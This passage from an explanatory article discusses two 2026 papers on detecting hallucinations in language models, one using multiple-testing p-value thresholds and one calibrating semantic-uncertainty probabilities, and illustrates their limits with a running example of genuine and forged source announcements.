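A better threshold doesn't tell a detector which source is right, but it can control how often the detector flags correct answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set thresholds with a calibration set of prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. For a new prompt, they calculate

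p = (1 + n) / (1 + N)

where N is the size of the calibration set and n is the number of its prompts whose scores are at least as high as the new one. A small p means that few correctly answered prompts looked so uncertain. Apart from a small safety margin, a detector with one score and a limit of 5% on false alarms flags the prompt if p is at most 0.05.

The method can also combine several scores. Each score adds another chance of a false alarm, so the method uses stricter cutoffs. With two scores and the same 5% limit on false alarms, it flags a prompt if either p-value is at most 0.017 or both are at most 0.033. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below the chosen limit with high probability, and the developer can choose that probability too.

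This guarantee applies to new prompts that resemble those in the calibration set. Suppose the set has 999 prompts without any conflict, and the ten samples disagree on 39 of them. Any disagreement on a new prompt then gives a p of at most 0.04, so the detector flags it. Suppose the system then receives genuine announcements, and each sample names Brook with probability 0.95. At least one sample disagrees in 40% of these cases, so the detector flags 40% of the correct answers. If such conflicts make up a tenth of all correctly answered prompts, the overall false-alarm rate is about 7.5%, above the guaranteed 5%.

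Li and colleagues write that the variety of the calibration set mainly affects how many errors the method detects, and that the false-alarm guarantee still holds. This is true only if the scores of correct answers have the same distribution in use as in the calibration set. They also count a prompt as correctly answered only if most of the sampled answers are right. A 6/4 split between Brook and Alder would probably not qualify, so flagging it might not count as a false alarm even if the user saw the correct answer.

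Adding past conflicts to the set would help, but if they are rare, most false alarms could still fall on them while the overall rate stays below 5%. A developer could instead use a separate set made only of genuine conflicts, and apply its threshold whenever the model's answers with and without the document differ. This would limit false alarms on Brook to 5%, but it would catch at most about 5% of equally convincing forgeries, because their scores have the same distribution as those of genuine conflicts.

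### Calibration against known probabilities

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tests whether a model's language can yield the posterior, the probability that the evidence justifies. The method first groups phrases that mean the same thing, as semantic entropy does. In one example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent cases stays at 0.60.

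Dixon uses a second step to convert totals such as the 0.60 into posterior probabilities, rather than treating the 0.60 itself as the probability that the case is urgent. To fit this conversion, Dixon generated evidence from a fixed statistical rule, so that the correct probability of each possible state could be calculated exactly. Two small OpenAI models each received 520 scenarios, of which 240 were used to fit the conversion and 100 were kept for the final test.

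The models' probabilities matched the posteriors on new cases only after conversion, and the accompanying error ranges were valid. In a separate test on descriptions of financial markets, probabilities derived from the models' language were more accurate than the numerical confidence the same models wrote out. The results were mostly stable when the wording changed, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

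Dixon also derives a limit on the error from incomplete or mistaken grouping. If the grouping and measurement errors add up to e, and phrases that express any of the listed states together have at least a share m of the model's probability, the total error in the state probabilities before conversion is at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the limit is 0.075 if m is 0.8 and 0.30 if m is 0.2. Hedged answers that name neither Alder nor Brook as chair would reduce m. Dixon recommends withholding the estimate when m is too small.

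Applying this to the announcement would require many cases with a known posterior, which depends on how often the source is wrong. Dixon warns that new kinds of evidence need new validation, so a conversion fitted to a reliable database should not be used for a forum. For the 95% source in the earlier calculation, the posterior for Brook is 89%. A perfectly calibrated system would report 89% whether the announcement was genuine or forged, and Brook would be wrong in about 11 of every 100 such conflicts.
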